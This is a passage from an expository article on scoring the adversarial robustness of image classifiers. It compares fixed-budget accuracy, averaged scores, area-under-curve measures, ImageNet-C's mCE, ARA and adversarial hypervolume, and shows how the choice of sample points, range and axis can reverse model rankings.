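Averaging accuracy over five attack budgets differs from averaging repeated measurements of one quantity. If someone weighs the same parcel five times, the errors partly cancel out, and the mean is usually more reliable than any one reading. Accuracy at each budget is a different quantity. The tester also normally uses the same images every time, so an unusually easy test set will raise all five figures together.

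Averaging over attack strengths does not cancel out the errors from a weak attack, because they all push measured accuracy upwards. These errors can be large. Dong and colleagues found that adversarial training and ADP, a defence that combines several networks, both scored 56.0% under the single-step fast gradient sign method at a perturbation budget of 8/255. Under the basic iterative method at the same budget, adversarial training scored 48.3% and ADP scored 12.2%. A tester who used only the single-step attack could therefore greatly overrate ADP, even with measurements at many budgets.

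A better argument for using several measurements is that a single known budget is easy to game. A developer who knows that the test uses 8/255 can train a classifier to withstand changes only up to that size. On two data sets, MNIST and the clothing images of Fashion-MNIST, Risse and colleagues found that the slope of each curve changed at about 0.1, the budget for which the classifier was trained. They regard this as a possible sign of overfitting, meaning that the classifier has adapted too closely to one test condition. They note that publishing a curve does not prevent overfitting but can help detect it.

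Averaging accuracy over several budgets makes tuning to a single budget less effective, since a classifier whose accuracy collapses just above 8/255 will lose points at 12/255 and 16/255. Averaging works less well if there are only two or three budgets and the developer knows them all.

### The precedent of ImageNet-C

Averaging over strengths is already standard practice in tests of ordinary image damage. *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2019) introduced ImageNet-C, a set of damaged photographs from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled images. ImageNet-C uses 15 types of corruption, including noise, blur, snow, fog and compression, each at five levels of severity, which gives 75 versions of the test set.

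One reason to average accuracy over severities is that a corruption such as noise can be harmless or ruinous depending on its strength. A fixed set of corruptions also keeps researchers from choosing only the conditions that suit their own classifier.

To calculate the score, let E(s, c) be the classifier's error rate on corruption c at severity s, and let A(s, c) be the error rate of AlexNet, an older neural network that serves as a reference. The corruption error for c is

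CE(c) = [E(1, c) + E(2, c) + E(3, c) + E(4, c) + E(5, c)] / [A(1, c) + A(2, c) + A(3, c) + A(4, c) + A(5, c)].

The mean corruption error (mCE) is the average of the 15 CE(c) values, usually written as a percentage. Lower is better, and AlexNet scores 100% by definition.

Dividing by AlexNet's errors adjusts for the difficulty of each corruption. Fog hides objects more than a change in brightness does, so without this step the harder corruptions would have more influence on the final score. The adjustment applies to each corruption as a whole, not to each severity. CE(c) is the classifier's average error across the five severities, weighted equally, divided by AlexNet's average error across the same severities.

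For example, Hendrycks and Dietterich found that ResNet-50, a newer network than AlexNet, had a mean corruption error (mCE) of 76.7%. Its corruption error was 57% for brightness and 89% for frosted-glass blur, so its advantage over AlexNet was much larger for brightness than for blur.

A classifier can have a low mCE even if damage raises its error rate sharply. ResNet-50's error rate on clean images was 23.9%, compared with 43.5% for AlexNet, so at any severity it could lose more accuracy than AlexNet and still make fewer errors. Hendrycks and Dietterich therefore defined the relative mCE, which replaces each error rate in the formula with its increase over the error rate on clean images. By this measure, ResNet seemed less robust than AlexNet, although its ordinary mCE was better. An averaged score for attacks can have the same problem, because a classifier with high clean accuracy can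 do well at small attack budgets even if its accuracy falls steeply as the budget grows.

### Weather does not choose its severity

Averaging over severities makes sense for fog because no one chooses its severity to cause errors. If each severity is weighted by how often it occurs, the average is the accuracy to expect over time. Hendrycks and Dietterich define corruption robustness this way, as average accuracy over corruptions drawn according to their approximate real-world frequency. However, they weight their five severities equally for convenience, not based on how often each one occurs.

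They define adversarial robustness differently, as accuracy under the worst change within a small budget. RobustBench makes the same distinction. It averages accuracy over types and severities for corruptions, where "there is no attacker", but for attacks it fixes the budget and searches for the worst case.

An attacker chooses the attack strength, and robust accuracy never rises as the budget grows, so an attacker who wants as many errors as possible will use the whole budget. In the invented example from the start, accuracy under attack A was 40% at 8/255 but averaged 60% over three budgets. An attacker who can make changes of up to 8/255 has no reason to use 2/255 a third of the time, so the average overstates how well the classifier would do against this attacker.

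Large changes may have drawbacks, such as a greater risk that a person will notice them. An attacker who worries about this might stop short of the limit, but would sensibly use the smallest change that works on each image rather than a strength chosen at random. The tester would then want to know these minimal distances, which an averaged score reflects only indirectly.

The analogy with weather works better if the uncertainty is about who will attack. One attacker may be able to send altered files straight to the classifier, while another has to get them past a human moderator and can make only small changes. If the tester can estimate how common each kind of attacker is, an average weighted by those shares gives the expected accuracy across attackers if each makes the largest changes they can. WDTA's weights for its four levels of attacker knowledge are based on similar reasoning.

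The weights in the average have to come from evidence about attackers, which is hard to find. The mix of attackers can also change in response to the classifier. If a classifier is easy to fool with changes of size 8/255, people who can make such changes have more reason to attack it. By contrast, the amount of fog on a road does not depend on how well a car's camera handles fog. Equal weights, chosen because nobody knows the right ones, are therefore harder to defend for attacks than for weather.

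### The case for one fixed budget

RobustBench uses a single budget for each combination of data set and norm: 8/255 under ℓ∞ and 0.5 under ℓ2 for CIFAR-10, and 4/255 under ℓ∞ for ImageNet. Croce and colleagues took these values from earlier research, which aimed to keep changes small enough that the correct label stays the same. Developers know the budget and train for it, and the leaderboard excludes types of classifier that standard attacks cannot test reliably, such as those that make random choices. Differences between entries are therefore fairly easy to interpret, and researchers can follow progress over several years on the same scale.

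This comparability is valuable, but it only requires a common rule, which can include several budgets. ImageNet-C scores are comparable because everyone uses the same five severities. A leaderboard could likewise fix a set of attack budgets.

Computing time is a stronger argument for a single budget. Robust accuracy is only as reliable as the search for adversarial examples used to measure it, and a thorough search takes a lot of computation. RobustBench runs the four attacks of AutoAttack in sequence, each only on the images that the previous attacks failed to break. Images that withstand all four take the most computing time, and there are more of them at smaller budgets. A tester who has to cover ten budgets in the time available for one can give each only a tenth of that time on average.

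One leaderboard entry shows what a weak search can miss. The defence's developers had reported 52.4% robust accuracy. AutoAttack reduced this to 18.50%, and Croce and colleagues reduced it to 7.40% by running one of the four attacks with 30 random starts instead of one. The better search lowered the figure by 45 points at the same budget. By comparison, doubling the budget from 4/255 to 8/255 lowered the accuracy of Risse and colleagues' four defended classifiers by 16 to 24 points. If a tester can run either one strong attack or ten weak ones, the strong attack is usually the better choice.

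A minimum-norm attack weakens this argument because it can produce the whole curve from one search per image. The search still has to be thorough, and Risse and colleagues acknowledge that approximating the curve for leading classifiers on large data sets takes a great deal of computation. A reasonable compromise is to devote most of the computation to the budget that matters most and look for crossings elsewhere with tests that need less computation. Those tests would give looser upper bounds, so their results should not be averaged with the main result as if they were equally reliable.

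### What evaluations do now

Fixed budgets remain common. *Is RobustBench/AutoAttack a suitable Benchmark for Adversarial Robustness?* (2021) describes CIFAR-10 with a budget of 8/255 as RobustBench's most commonly reported task. In 2021 the leaderboard had 63 entries for this task, and the best had a robust accuracy of 66.56%. By July 2026, Bunzel counted 98 entries for it and 186 across four combinations of data set and norm.

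The leaderboard may no longer reflect the latest work. All 98 models date from 2018 to 2024. In August 2025, Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source software, listed the last update to RobustBench's code as 31 March 2025.

Even at a fixed budget, which model ranks first depends on the attack. Bunzel ranks a model called MeanSparse first, with 75.28% accuracy under AutoAttack. RobustBench's list of downloadable models ranks MeanSparse second, with 73.10%, behind the model with 73.71%. This is probably because the list shows the lowest accuracy that any known attack has achieved, as it does for several older entries, and another attack reduced MeanSparse's accuracy more than AutoAttack did.

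Some testers also save computing time in ways that make their figures harder to compare with those on the RobustBench leaderboard. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) reports results from three of AutoAttack's four attacks on a quarter of the CIFAR-10 test images. Its accuracy figures are about half a percentage point higher than RobustBench's.

Other recent papers combine attacks at one budget. *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* (2026) uses a budget of 8/255 unless it states otherwise. It reports separate results for several attacks, the share of images classified correctly under every one of them, and a result for AutoAttack.

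Some researchers report several budgets, as Risse and Dong and their colleagues had urged. *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) lists AutoAttack results separately for 8/255, 12/255, 16/255 and 32/255. *Mind Your Margin and Boundary* (2026) also lists its AutoAttack results by budget, starting at 1/255. It studies classifiers trained on very small synthetic data sets, and these classifiers can be so fragile that even the smallest budget is informative. With 50 training images per class, one method's CIFAR-10 accuracy fell from 69.81% to 43.00% at 1/255. Readers of either table can see the accuracy at each budget and calculate an average with weights that suit the intended use.

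## What an averaged score measures

An averaged score may not equal the classifier's accuracy at any single attack strength, although it looks like an accuracy. It has two exact interpretations. One is a distance, which depends on how much an attacker must change each input to cause an error. The other is the probability that the classifier withstands an attacker of random strength.

### The average as a distance

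The mathematics is simplest for the area under the curve, which averages over every strength from 0 to a maximum E instead of a few sample points:

A(E) = (area under R(ε) from ε = 0 to ε = E) / E.

Consider one input x at a time. The classifier gets x right at every budget below its minimal distance ρ(x), and wrong from there on. A curve for this input alone has height 1 from zero to ρ(x) and height 0 afterwards. The area under it up to E is ρ(x) if the drop comes before E, and E otherwise. In other words, it is the smaller of the two numbers, min(ρ(x), E). The accuracy curve is the average of these single-input curves, so the area under it is the average of their areas:

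A(E) = (mean of min(ρ(x), E) over all test inputs) / E.

For example, suppose five test inputs have minimal distances of 0, 1, 3, 6 and 12, in units of 1/255, and E is 8. Capping the distances at 8 gives 0, 1, 3, 6 and 8, which have a mean of 3.6. Dividing by E gives 3.6 / 8 = 0.45.

The curve gives the same answer. Accuracy is 80% for budgets between 0 and 1, 60% between 1 and 3, 40% between 3 and 6, and 20% between 6 and 8. The area is therefore

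0.8 × 1 + 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 3 + 0.2 × 2 = 3.6,

and dividing by 8 again gives 0.45.

Resistance beyond E does not raise the score, so the input with a distance of 12 would count the same if its distance were 100. Below E, only the total increase in distance across inputs matters, so raising one input's distance from 0 to 4 adds as much to the score as raising four inputs' distances by 1 each. If E is larger than every distance, no distance is cut off, and the area before dividing by E is the mean minimal distance.

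With a few sample points, each input's score is the total weight of the points below its minimal distance. If the points are 2, 4 and 8, with equal weights, the five inputs score 0, 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1. The averaged score is 0.40 instead of 0.45 because of where the points lie.

Like the measured curve, a score based on the distances that an attack has found is an upper bound.

### The average as a probability

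Now suppose that an attacker's strength is random. It equals ε1 with probability w1, ε2 with probability w2, and so on up to εn. The attacker tries to fool the classifier on an input drawn at random from the test set. At strength ε1 the classifier withstands the attack with probability R(ε1). If the strength does not depend on the input, the overall probability of withstanding the attack is

w1 × R(ε1) + w2 × R(ε2) + … + wn × R(εn).

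An averaged score is the weighted average of a model's accuracy at n attack strengths, with weights w1 to wn. By choosing the weights, a tester makes an assumption about how often attacks of each strength occur.

The area under the curve corresponds to an attacker whose strength is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and E. With E = 8, this attacker fails on an input with a distance of 3 when the strength is below 3, which happens three-eighths of the time. The five inputs' chances of withstanding the attack are 0, 1/8, 3/8, 6/8 and 1, and their mean is again 0.45.

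McCoppin, Dawson and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Adversarial Robustness with Expected Viable Performance*, a paper from the US Air Force Research Laboratory, start from this interpretation. They adopt a definition from cognitive science, in which the robustness of a system s is its expected performance:

robustness(s) = ∫ f(s, δ) p(δ) dδ.

Here f(s, δ) is the system's performance under changes of size δ, and p(δ) is the probability density of that size. When testers know nothing about the intended use, McCoppin and colleagues suggest a uniform density as a reference. This is convenient, but it still means assuming that attackers are as likely to use a strength between 0 and 1 as one between 7 and 8.

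### When the weights describe real attackers

An attacker who can freely choose any strength up to 8 will choose 8, so the chance of withstanding the attack is R(8). For the five inputs, R(8) is 20%, less than half the averaged score.

Weights make sense when circumstances limit some attackers more than others, as in the earlier example of the human moderator. Suppose that 70% of the altered images reaching a content filter must get past the moderator, which limits the changes to size 2, while the other 30% arrive directly and can have changes of size 8. With the five inputs above, the filter withstands

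0.7 × 60% + 0.3 × 20% = 48%

of these attacks. The weights must count attacks and not people, because one well-equipped attacker may send half of all the altered images.

Even with accurate weights, the calculation fails if attackers can choose their inputs, because an attacker who finds the input with a distance of 1 needs very little strength to succeed. The average is also a poor guide if an attacker needs only one success. A malware author, for example, can try many programs until one gets through. An averaged score is more useful for forecasting the number of errors when many attackers, whose limits the tester knows, attack inputs they did not choose for their weakness.

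### Two classifiers with the same average

Two classifiers can have the same average accuracy but respond very differently to stronger attacks. For example, hypothetical model C is 50% accurate at every strength from 0 to 8, while hypothetical model D is 100% accurate up to strength 4 and 0% accurate beyond it. Both average 50% over the full range.

C and D tie under both interpretations. Half of C's inputs have a minimal distance of zero and the other half have a distance of at least 8, while all of D's inputs have a distance of about 4. When distances are capped at 8, the mean is 4 for both. An attacker whose strength is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 8 fails half the time against either.

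Anyone who knew the attackers' maximum strength would clearly prefer either C or D. If attackers cannot exceed strength 3, D gets every input right and C gets half right. If they can reach strength 6, C still gets half right and D gets none right.

The models also differ when one attacker submits several inputs. Suppose the attacker's strength is random, as before, but stays the same for ten inputs. D has a 50% chance of classifying all ten correctly and a 50% chance of getting all ten wrong. C will probably get about five wrong whatever the strength, and has only about a 1 in 1,000 chance of getting all ten right. Both models make five errors on average. D is better if a single error would be disastrous, while C is better if the operator can tolerate some errors but not getting all ten wrong.

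### Ordinary accuracy in a security score

C's accuracy never falls as attack strength grows, so all its errors occur even without an attack. An averaged score does not distinguish these errors from those an attacker causes.

The mixing is most obvious when ε = 0 is one of the sample points. For the five inputs, equal weights at 2, 4 and 8 give an average of 40%. Adding a fourth point at zero, where accuracy is 80%, raises the average to 50%. If the weights are treated as probabilities, the tester is now assuming that a quarter of the inputs come from people who are not attacking. If that share is right, the average is a reasonable forecast of overall accuracy, but it is a weaker measure of security. A developer could raise it by one percentage point by improving accuracy on unaltered inputs by four percentage points, without improving accuracy at the other three strengths.

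Leaving out zero reduces this effect but does not remove it. An input that the classifier gets wrong without an attack counts as an error at every strength, so ordinary accuracy limits the whole curve. The area under the curve is in fact a product:

A(E) = R(0) × m,

where m is the mean of min(ρ(x), E) / E over only those inputs that the classifier gets right without an attack. In the example, four of the five inputs qualify. Their distances, cut off at 8, have a mean of 4.5, so m is 4.5 / 8 = 0.5625, and 0.8 × 0.5625 = 0.45. R(0) is ordinary accuracy, and m measures how well the correct answers hold up under attack. Two classifiers can have the same product for very different reasons.

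### The area above a random guesser

Woods, Chen and Teuscher (2019), in *Adversarial Explanations for Understanding Image Classification Decisions and Improved Neural Network Robustness*, proposed the Accuracy-Robustness Area (ARA), which gives no credit for accuracy that a naive classifier could achieve. If N is the naive classifier's accuracy and S is the strength at which the tested classifier's accuracy falls to N, then

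ARA = area between R(ε) and the level N, from ε = 0 to ε = S.

With ten equally common classes, random guessing gives N = 10%. If accuracy falls in a straight line from R(0) to N, the area is a triangle, and ARA = ½ × S × (R(0) − N). The tester need not choose a maximum strength, which Woods and colleagues consider an advantage over measures with an arbitrary limit.

With two equally common classes, a program that gives the same answer to every input is right half the time, and no attack can lower its accuracy. Its curve is the same as Model C's, so its averaged score ties with Model D's. With the correction, its ARA is zero.

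Woods and colleagues calculated ARA from minimal distances. They attacked images until they had results for 1,000 correctly labelled ones, and recorded a distance of zero for every image the classifier got wrong without an attack. They measured distance as the ℓ2 norm divided by the square root of the number of colour values, so the distance from an all-black image to an all-white one is 1.

In one comparison on CIFAR-10, an adversarially trained network from other researchers had 90.9% accuracy on clean images and an ARA of 0.0124. Woods and colleagues' network had only 68.4% accuracy on clean images but an ARA of 0.0197. The two networks' accuracy curves crossed at a distance of about 0.013, beyond which Woods and colleagues' network was more accurate.

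On this scale, the usual ℓ2 budget of 0.5 for CIFAR-10, which RobustBench uses, is about 0.009. At that budget, the network with the lower ARA was therefore more accurate. The other network's higher ARA came from resisting larger changes. That resistance may still be useful. Woods and colleagues note that changes of size 0.013 are generally invisible, so attackers have little reason to stop at the usual budget.

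The paper's main ImageNet result is an ARA of 0.0053, compared with 0.0022 for the previous best method, randomized smoothing, which can prove that an answer will not change. If the randomized smoothing figure counts only proven answers, it is a lower bound, while the new figure comes from an attack and is an upper bound. Part of the difference may therefore come from how the two were measured.

McCoppin and colleagues later criticised ARA for rewarding accuracy that is better than guessing but too low to be useful. Their own measure is also an area, but it includes only strengths at which the classifier meets a minimum acceptable accuracy. They also note that subtracting the guesser's accuracy gives more weight to good performance against small changes, and less to the range of changes a classifier can tolerate. For example, suppose there are ten classes and model C's accuracy falls to zero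 beyond strength 8. The full area is 4 for both C and D, but the area above the guesser's 10% is 0.4 × 8 = 3.2 for C and 0.9 × 4 = 3.6 for D.

### Dividing by the starting accuracy

Another correction is to divide by ordinary accuracy. Kunhardt, Deza and Poggio (2021), in *The Effects of Image Distribution and Task on Adversarial Robustness*, wanted to know whether networks that recognise digits are more robust than networks that recognise objects. Their digit networks started at about 99% accuracy on MNIST, while the best object networks reached about 80% on CIFAR-10, so a plain area would have given the digit networks a head start. They proposed an interval measure, here called I:

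I = (area under R(ε) from ε0 to ε1) / (R(ε0) × (ε1 − ε0)).

A value of 1 means that accuracy does not fall between ε0 and ε1, and a value near 0 means that it collapses almost immediately. If the interval starts at zero, I equals m, the average over the inputs that the classifier gets right without an attack.

Kunhardt and colleagues trained 20 networks of each of three designs on each data set, then attacked the networks with the fast gradient sign method at nine budgets from 0 to 0.3. The digit networks had higher values of I for all three designs, at every stage of training except the first for one design. To compare the two tasks on the same kind of image, the researchers then blended digits with photographs and trained networks to name either the digit or the object. Those trained to name the digit were generally more robust. The researchers concluded that both the images and the task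 affect robustness.

These results come from a single-step attack, which the researchers do not consider strong. Some of the CIFAR-10 curves also rose again at high budgets, which a true accuracy curve cannot do. The researchers link this rise to budgets so large that the image can saturate, with many colour values at their minimum or maximum.

Kunhardt and colleagues note that the experimenter chooses the interval and that the measure does not certify robustness. They add that it can mislead when the classifiers have different numbers of classes. A classifier that drops from 100% accuracy to random guessing keeps half its accuracy if there are two classes, but only a tenth if there are ten.

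A more basic problem is that an improvement can lower the score. Suppose a developer fixes the first of the five inputs, so that the classifier gets it right unless an attacker changes it by at least 1. The distances are now 1, 1, 3, 6 and 12. The area under the curve rises from 0.45 to 0.475, but ordinary accuracy rises from 80% to 100%, so I falls from 0.5625 to 0.475 even though the new classifier is at least as good on every input. For the same reason, Model C gets a perfect 1 and Model D gets 0.5, the reverse of their order under ARA.

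Other researchers make similar corrections at individual budgets. *RobustBlack* (2024), a study of black-box attacks, reports attack success rates because robust accuracy depends as much on a classifier's initial accuracy as on its intrinsic robustness. If the success rate counts only inputs that the classifier got right before the attack, subtracting it from 1 gives R(ε) / R(0). This ratio can also fall when a classifier improves.

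In *Streaming Adversarial Robustness in Fuzzy ARTMAP*, Cairns, Brito da Silva and colleagues (2026) tested classifiers that learn from each example only once, using attack budgets from 0.05 to 0.35 and leaving out zero. Their main results cover only inputs that the classifier labelled correctly before the attack, and an appendix gives results for all inputs. Readers can compare the two to see whether a classifier is robust or merely gets few inputs right to begin with.

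### Averaging confidence instead of accuracy

Guo, Gong and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring the Adversarial Frontier*, replaced accuracy with confidence. Most classifiers give each class a confidence between 0 and 1. The margin is the confidence in the correct class minus the highest confidence in any other class. For one input, let F(ε) be the smallest margin that an attacker can produce with a change of size ε, or zero if the classifier errs. The adversarial hypervolume is the area under F(ε) up to a maximum budget E. With ten equal steps and the budget rescaled to run from 0 to 1, it is approximately

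[F(E/10) + F(2E/10) + … + F(E)] / 10,

averaged over the test inputs. Guo and colleagues found that the error from using steps became negligible beyond about ten points.

If every positive margin counted as 1, the score would be the area under the accuracy curve. A correct answer with a margin of 0.1 therefore earns a tenth of the credit it would earn in an averaged accuracy score. Guo and colleagues wanted to use the size of the margin to distinguish classifiers with similar robust accuracy and to detect small benefits from weak defences.

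They tested CIFAR-10 classifiers with a 20-step gradient attack at budgets up to 8/255 under ℓ∞. They describe accuracy and hypervolume as generally consistent, but some of their results disagree sharply:

| Classifier | Clean accuracy | Accuracy at 8/255 | Hypervolume |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large network from RobustBench | 92.44% | 72.35% | 0.429 |
| Small network from RobustBench | 86.86% | 57.71% | 0.364 |
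| Small network, Guo and colleagues' training | 90.15% | 54.70% | 0.462 |
| The same, trained without synthetic images | 86.60% | 40.84% | 0.563 |

The last classifier has the lowest accuracy in both columns and the highest hypervolume. Removing the synthetic training images lowered its robust accuracy by 14 points but raised its hypervolume by 0.1. Guo and colleagues suggest that it had become over-confident and conclude that testers need both measures.

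This problem follows from how the hypervolume is defined. A neural network usually calculates a raw score for each class and then converts the scores into confidences that add up to 1. If a developer doubles all the raw scores, the classifier gives the same answers but with more confidence. The hypervolume rises, while the accuracy curve stays the same. A developer could therefore climb a leaderboard without making any attack harder.

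The evidence that hypervolume detects small benefits is also weak. Guo and colleagues tried three simple defences that process images before classification, such as JPEG compression. Against ℓ∞ attacks of strength 8/255, all three slightly raised an ordinary network's accuracy, from zero to between 1.6% and 5.9%. But all three lowered its hypervolume, from 0.061 to 0.039 or less.

Robust accuracy and hypervolume agree better in their ImageNet results, where both are generally higher for stronger defences. However, the defended classifiers lost only about 3 points of accuracy at 4/255, so the attack may have been too weak to test them properly.

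### Areas in newer benchmarks

Two works from 2026 average performance over attack strengths, but neither averages confidence. *ARB4WM* (2026) tests world models, which learn to predict how an environment responds to actions. It measures the area under a curve of task scores at several attack budgets, and reports performance without an attack separately.

Scionis and colleagues compare each classifier with a "defense frontier", the highest robust accuracy any tested classifier achieves at each budget. Their Defense Optimality Index combines a classifier's gap to this frontier over the whole range of budgets. They introduced it because rankings under AutoAttack were unstable. When they varied the budget, 17 CIFAR-10 defences moved by at least five places under ℓ2, and all ten ImageNet defences moved by at least two places under ℓ∞.

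The index produces one ranking without a reference budget, but the ranking still depends on how attack strengths are weighted. If the gap is the area between the frontier and the classifier's curve over a common range, it equals the area under the frontier minus the area under the classifier's curve. The frontier is the same for every classifier, so the ranking is the same as with the plain area, and every strength in the range is still weighted as if it were equally likely.

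## How the choice of sample points changes the score

Two testers can run the same attack on the same classifiers and rank them differently if they average accuracy over different attack budgets. The table gives invented results for two classifiers under ℓ∞ attacks, with budgets in units of 1/255.

| Budget | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.95 | 0.80 |
| 1 | 0.80 | 0.75 |
| 2 | 0.55 | 0.70 |
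| 4 | 0.15 | 0.60 |
| 8 | 0.00 | 0.42 |

A is more accurate on unaltered images (a budget of 0) and at a budget of 1, while B is more accurate at budgets of 2 and above. Over the points 0, 1 and 2, A has the higher mean, 0.767 against 0.750. Averaging over all five points puts B well ahead, with a mean of 0.654 against 0.490 for A.

A tester with five measurements can choose any of 31 subsets to average. Model A has the higher mean in four of these, the models tie in one, and model B has the higher mean in the other 26. The four that favour A use only budgets of 2 or lower, and someone selling model A could make it score higher than B by reporting any one of them.

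### Spacing

The budgets in the table double from 1 upwards. Three of the five points lie in the lowest quarter of the range, so a plain mean gives 60% of its weight to accuracy under weak attacks or no attack. This helps A, which does well only at those three points.

The trapezoid rule corrects for uneven spacing. It joins neighbouring points with straight lines and takes the area underneath. For each pair of neighbours, the tester multiplies the average of the two accuracies by the distance between the two budgets. For model A, this gives

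0.875 × 1 + 0.675 × 1 + 0.35 × 2 + 0.075 × 4 = 2.55,

and dividing by the length of the range, 8, gives 0.319. The same calculation for B gives 4.84 / 8 = 0.605. The five points now have weights of 6.25%, 12.5%, 18.75%, 37.5% and 25%, instead of 20% each. A's score is 17 percentage points below its plain mean, but B's is only 5 points lower because its curve is flatter.

The spacing of the sample points can reverse a ranking even if the range stays the same. Suppose both curves run straight between the measured points, and a tester takes the plain mean at 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75, 1 and 8. A leads B by 0.729 to 0.716. The trapezoid rule puts B ahead again on the same six points, by 0.609 to 0.459, but it overrates A because it uses a straight line from 1 to 8 and misses the steep fall in between.

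Kunhardt and colleagues used the trapezoid rule on an uneven set of budgets: 0, 0.0125, 0.025, 0.05, 0.1, 0.15, 0.2, 0.25 and 0.3. Four of the nine lie in the lowest sixth of the range. Together they get 25% of the weight under the trapezoid rule, compared with 44% in a plain mean.

In *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries*, Kang, Sun and colleagues (2019) compare different kinds of attack, such as artificial fog and snow. Their score for each kind averages accuracy over six strengths. They warn that testing too many or too few strengths in one part of the range can make an attack look "artificially strong or weak".

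Their solution is to match the strengths by difficulty. For each attack, they list strengths that double from a minimum to a maximum, and record the best accuracy that adversarial training achieves at each. They then choose the six strengths whose accuracies come closest to those for a reference ℓ∞ attack. For an attack that covers the image with a computer-generated texture, they picked six strengths out of ten. The score is

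100 × (sum of the model's six accuracies) / (sum of the six best accuracies from adversarial training).

Normalizing the scores makes them easier to compare across attacks, but it does not settle how much small changes should count compared with large ones. For any one attack, the denominator is the same for every model, so the models rank exactly as they would on a plain mean of the six accuracies.

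### Range

The next table shows the trapezoid-rule scores for A and B with four different upper limits. The rule removes the spacing problem, but the ranking still changes with the upper limit.

| Upper limit | Area for A | Area for B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.875 | 0.775 |
| 2 | 0.775 | 0.750 |
| 4 | 0.563 | 0.700 |
| 8 | 0.319 | 0.605 |

If the curves run straight between points, they cross at a budget of 1.25, but A has the larger area until the upper limit reaches about 2.3, because its advantage against weaker attacks outweighs its deficit against stronger ones. An attacker with a budget of 2 would therefore do more damage to A than to B, even though A has the larger area up to that budget.

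Kang and colleagues start the range at the largest strength at which an adversarially trained network under attack is still about as accurate as an ordinary network is on unaltered images. On a 100-class subset of ImageNet, this meant an accuracy within 3 percentage points of 87%. They end the range at the smallest strength that either pushes the adversarially trained network below 25% accuracy or produces images that confuse people.

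They insisted on a wide range of attack strengths because testing only small changes would have overstated the robustness of one of their networks. The network, trained to resist ℓ2 changes, seemed to cope well with a weak image-warping attack, but its accuracy fell sharply at greater strengths.

Kunhardt and colleagues stopped at 0.3 because many undefended classifiers have difficulty with changes of that size. That reason is based on what classifiers can withstand rather than on what attackers can do, so a limit chosen this way will tend to rise as defences improve.

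McCoppin and colleagues object to measures that require the tester to choose a maximum change, because this gives the tester "user degrees of freedom", or room to influence the result. In their own measure, the minimum acceptable accuracy sets each model's upper limit, but the tester's choice of that minimum can also reverse a ranking. Before any division by the range, A has an area of 1.03 and B has 0.78 if the minimum is 75%, but A has 1.18 and B has 1.50 if it is 70%.

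McCoppin and colleagues found the same effect in real CIFAR-10 models. With a minimum above about 95%, the model without adversarial training scored best. Between 85% and 95%, a model trained against ℓ2 changes of 0.25 scored best, and at lower minimums, models trained against larger changes did. They regard this as an advantage because users can set the minimum to suit their application, but this holds only if users set it before seeing the scores.

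Scionis and colleagues extend the range until even their defence frontier reaches zero, so they don't have to choose a limit. Ranking models by area then gives the same order as ranking them by mean minimal distance. However, resistance to very large changes counts in full, even if no attacker could make such changes unnoticed.

How often the upper limit matters depends on the norm. Scionis and colleagues, who tested 30 models, show a pair whose ℓ2 curves cross beyond the usual budget, but they observed only one such crossing under ℓ∞, on ImageNet. Extending an ℓ∞ test beyond the usual budget may therefore change few rankings. Adding smaller budgets probably matters more, because Scionis and colleagues also found many changes of rank under ℓ∞.

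### Endpoints

Model A has a mean accuracy of 0.767 over attack strengths 0, 1 and 2, compared with 0.750 for model B. Without strength 0, the mean is 0.675 for A and 0.725 for B, so B scores higher. The ranking depends on whether the tester counts ordinary accuracy, measured at strength 0, as part of the security score.

Even spacing leaves a smaller error, because a plain mean gives the endpoints too much weight. An endpoint has a stretch of curve on only one side, so the trapezoid rule gives it half the weight of an inner point. On the points 0, 4 and 8, A has a plain mean of 0.367 and a trapezoid area of 0.313. B's two figures are almost equal, at 0.607 and 0.605. The difference shrinks as the number of points grows.

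### Linear and logarithmic axes

On a linear axis, the stretch from 4 to 8 is four times as long as the stretch from 1 to 2, but on a logarithmic axis the two count equally because every doubling has the same length. From 1 to 8, the trapezoid area is 0.239 for A and 0.581 for B on a linear axis, and 0.367 for A and 0.628 for B on a logarithmic axis.

A logarithmic axis is reasonable if the tester believes that an attacker's limit is as likely to lie between 1 and 2 as between 4 and 8. The axis cannot include zero, so the tester must choose a smallest budget, and this choice can change the ranking. If the curves are straight between 0 and 1 and the logarithmic axis starts at 1/128 of a colour step, A beats B by 0.753 to 0.741. An ordinary image file stores only whole steps, so it cannot record changes that small. As the starting point moves closer to zero, the score approaches ordinary accuracy.

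### How far the area can be from the truth

The trapezoid rule joins the sample points with straight lines, but nobody has measured the curve between them. According to *Adaptive quadrature* in the Encyclopedia of Mathematics, an area calculated from a few values of an unknown function can be wrong by any amount unless something else is known about the function. Here the error is limited because accuracy lies between 0 and 1 and never rises with the budget.

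Take two neighbouring budgets, such as 2 and 4. Model A has an accuracy of 0.55 at the first and 0.15 at the second, so between them its accuracy is at most 0.55 and at least 0.15. The area over this stretch is therefore between 0.15 × 2 and 0.55 × 2. Adding the stretches gives two limits for the whole area:

upper sum = each width × the accuracy at its left end, added together

lower sum = each width × the accuracy at its right end, added together.

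For A, the upper sum is 0.95 × 1 + 0.80 × 1 + 0.55 × 2 + 0.15 × 4 = 3.45, and the lower sum is 0.80 × 1 + 0.55 × 1 + 0.15 × 2 + 0 × 4 = 1.65. Dividing both by 8 puts the true area between 0.206 and 0.431. For B, it is between 0.541 and 0.669.

The trapezoid area lies halfway between the two sums, so its error is at most half the gap between them, or 0.113 for A and 0.064 for B. A's highest possible area is well below B's lowest, so no behaviour between the sample points could reverse the ranking on this range.

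On shorter ranges the ranking is less certain:

| Range | Possible area for A | Possible area for B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 2 | 0.675 to 0.875 | 0.725 to 0.775 |
| 0 to 4 | 0.413 to 0.713 | 0.663 to 0.738 |
| 0 to 8 | 0.206 to 0.431 | 0.541 to 0.669 |

A has the higher trapezoid area on the range from 0 to 2, but the possible values overlap, so B could have the larger true area. These limits account only for uncertainty between the sample points, not for errors in the measured accuracies, which a weak attack would raise.

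### How many points are enough

With n equal intervals from 0 to E, the upper and lower sums differ only in their first and last terms, and the largest possible error simplifies to

(R(0) − R(E)) / (2n).

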